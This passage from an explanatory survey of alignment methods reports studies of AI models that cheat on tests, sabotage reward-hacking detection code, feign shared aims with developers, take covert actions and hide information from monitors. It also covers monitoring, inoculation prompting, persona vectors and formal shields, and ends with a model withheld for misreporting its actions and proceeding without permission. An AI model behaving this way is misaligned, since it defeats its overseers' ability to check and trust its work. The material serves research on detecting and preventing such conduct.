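| Customer-support model: denials of a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of the coding model's attempts to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% to 2%. False alarms on the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest programs.

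Much of the improvement came from the model changing its behaviour. In the coding test, it mostly switched to reasoning that already led to correct programs, rather than continuing to cheat and admitting it. Developers will welcome that in a product, but it is a problem for researchers who want to know how an existing model misbehaves, because the training changes the behaviour they want to study.

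The method also helped with a model that nobody had tampered with. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of the model's reasoning correctly predicted whether the answer would be safe 70.2% of the time, up from 60.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The evidence that the reasoning affected the answer more than before is weaker. On a test of ethical judgements, the share of chains of reasoning with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer went from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, while the chains almost doubled in length. Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether the gains survive further training or extend to stronger models whose reasoning became obscure on its own.

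In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to state how a hint or a pressure in the prompt affected them. In one of their three methods, the model learns from examples written by a copy of itself that had extra guidance. In another, a language model grades the reasoning directly, which OpenAI advises against in its guidelines.

Fu and colleagues' more general contribution is a way to measure how often a monitor catches answers that depended on a hint. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 40% of attempts without a hint and 80% with it, and a monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of the wrong answers given with the hint. At least half of those answers would not have occurred without the hint, but nobody can tell which. If exactly half depended on it, the monitor may have caught all of them or as few as 20%. An existing score gives only the upper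 end of this range, while Fu and colleagues report both ends. Their training generally raised both, but in one test with a small Qwen model the upper end rose by 12.45 points and the lower end fell by 6.22.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it to follow that description. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, then trains on the improved versions. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to recall the relevant rules in its chain of thought and reason about them before it acts. With both methods, the model still has to learn what the written rules mean and when they apply.

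OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that after the models were trained on a set of principles against scheming, the rate of covert actions in a varied set of tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

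These effects are large, but rare and serious failures remained. The trained models may also have become better at recognising tests, so part of the drop might not carry over to ordinary use. Training a model to write about its principles also makes its reasoning harder to interpret, because a paragraph about honesty may reflect a decision or only repeat wording the model learned in training.

### Cheating that spreads, and a changed prompt that contains it

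Reward hacking can affect far more than the task on which a model learned it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where such cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to end a program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

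When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

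The researchers had more success when they changed the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This method is called *inoculation prompting*, and its results fit the finding of Betley and colleagues that training on insecure code does not cause broader misconduct when the user has asked for such code. If the prompt permits cheating, cheating is not evidence that the model is the sort of character that breaks rules.

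Inoculation limits how far cheating spreads to other behavior but doesn't stop the cheating itself, so developers still have to fix the tests. They also need to know roughly what kind of misconduct the prompt should permit. To write one that covered the attack on Hugging Face, they would have had to imagine the attack first.

### Changing the network's internal activity

Researchers can act on a network's representations instead of changing rewards or prompts. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues look for the direction in a language model's activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up. They instruct the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first.

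Suppose the model's average activity is (0.9, 0.4) with the trait and (0.1, 0.4) without it. The persona vector is the difference, (0.8, 0). If the model's activity while answering is (0.7, 0.4), subtracting half the vector changes it to (0.3, 0.4), which weakens the trait. On open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, subtracting persona vectors reduced all three traits, but strong corrections also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

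Adding the vector during training was less damaging. If a data set tends to make a model malicious, the vector supplies the malice, so the model can fit the data with less malice built into its weights. The researchers remove the vector before anyone uses the model. Inoculation prompting may work for a similar reason, with the prompt in place of the vector.

This kind of steering works on traits that people have named and that correspond to a fairly simple direction. It helps little with concepts that people don't have, or with procedures spread over many layers. A direction can also affect several behaviors, so weakening the one for malice might make a model worse at writing a convincing villain.

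### Forcing a network to use human concepts

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network use concepts that people chose before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built image networks in two parts. In the network that identifies birds, the first part estimates 112 named features, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part names the species from those estimates alone. A person who sees that the network has mistaken a black wing for a brown one can correct that value, and the second part updates its answer.

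On the birds, an ordinary network was right about 82% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% for versions with a bottleneck. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts were signs that doctors already use, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how well the chosen concepts cover the task. People also have to label the concepts in the training images, and nobody has a list of concepts for everything a chatbot might discuss.

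The concept names can also mislead. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can encode extra information in the concept values. An estimate of 0.71 for "black wing" might come to indicate one species and 0.74 another, although both mean roughly the same to a reader. This is the same weakness as a private code in a chain of thought. Designers can reduce it by allowing only yes or no for each concept, but this usually lowers accuracy further.

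### Checking the output instead of the thinking

All the methods so far try to shape what happens inside the network. A hand-specified checker can instead accept only outputs that pass a test, without restricting how the network thinks. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a modest version for questions about financial reports. The checker tests a model's arithmetic and the sources of its figures without being given the right answer.

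Mathematics allows a much stricter check. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small hand-written program can verify every step. It learned by reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero did, but with accepted proofs in place of won games. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. A mathematician who trusts the checker can accept a proof without understanding how AlphaProof searched for it, however strange the search was.

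The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the one its author had in mind. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem with such a subtraction can have a correct proof and still be false in the sense its author intended.

Agents that act in the world need a check on every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues place a *shield* between the agent and its environment. The shield contains a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. It replaces any action that could lead to a violation of the rule with a safe one, and lets all other actions through.

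Suppose an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds 10 litres each minute, and users draw between 0 and 4. The tank must never overflow or run short, so a shield overrides any choice that could break this rule. If the agent chooses to open the valve at 93 litres, the shield closes it because the level could reach 103. If the agent chooses to close the valve at 3 litres, the shield opens it because users might need 4. At every level from 0 to 100, at least one of the two choices is safe, so the shield can always enforce the rule, whatever the agent has learned.

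Now suppose the agent earns reward for keeping the level as close as possible to 50 litres, and it learns to open and close the valve every few minutes, which wears the valve out within a month. The shield permitted every one of those actions because the rule covers only the water level. A designer who foresees the problem can add a minimum time between valve changes, but the proof can't be used to discover that such a rule is missing.

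The model of the environment can also be wrong. The proof is correct for a tank whose users draw at most 4 litres a minute, so the shield allows the agent to close the valve at 5 litres because it calculates that at least 1 litre will remain. If someone attaches a hose that draws 12 litres a minute, the shield will still allow this, and the tank will run dry.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

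In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems. Their proposal has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that, before a system acts, proves its effects will be acceptable or bounds the probability of harm. They argue that ordinary testing can reveal dangers but cannot establish their absence, and that AI may help build the world models. They also describe weaker versions that could benefit society before anyone achieves a full proof.

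Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. To prove that a molecule will not injure anyone, a verifier would need a far more complete and precise model of human biology than any that exists, and detailed data about the people exposed to the molecule. He doubts that AI will provide such a model and data soon.

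The tank example supports both sides. The shield can guarantee that the tank won't overflow because an engineer can list everything that affects the water level. No amount of reward training could give that guarantee. For a chatbot that advises a patient, nobody can write such a list or the safety rule to enforce. Formal checks therefore look most promising for software, mathematics and machinery with a narrow task. For open-ended work, writing a specification worth proving is harder than proving that a system meets it.

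### Freezing a system and testing each version

Freezing a system's weights helps to keep its test results valid but means giving up continuous learning. It is not enough for an agent that keeps notes or rewrites its own scaffold, because its behaviour can still change. To reproduce such an agent's behaviour, a developer has to save its memory, tools and program along with its weights.

Developers can instead let a system change between numbered versions and test each one. If a system misbehaves in 1% of cases, a test of 300 independent cases has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault at least once. An agent that updates itself every night would have to be tested on 300 cases every morning, and detecting rarer faults would take many more. Saved versions also let a developer restore an earlier one, although this does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

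OpenAI similarly checks its models between stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company evaluates monitorability both during training and before release. Because of such checks, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to keep the same base model and train it further with reinforcement learning. Because it had tested Astra before anyone outside the company depended on it, OpenAI could return to an earlier point and discard the conduct it disliked.
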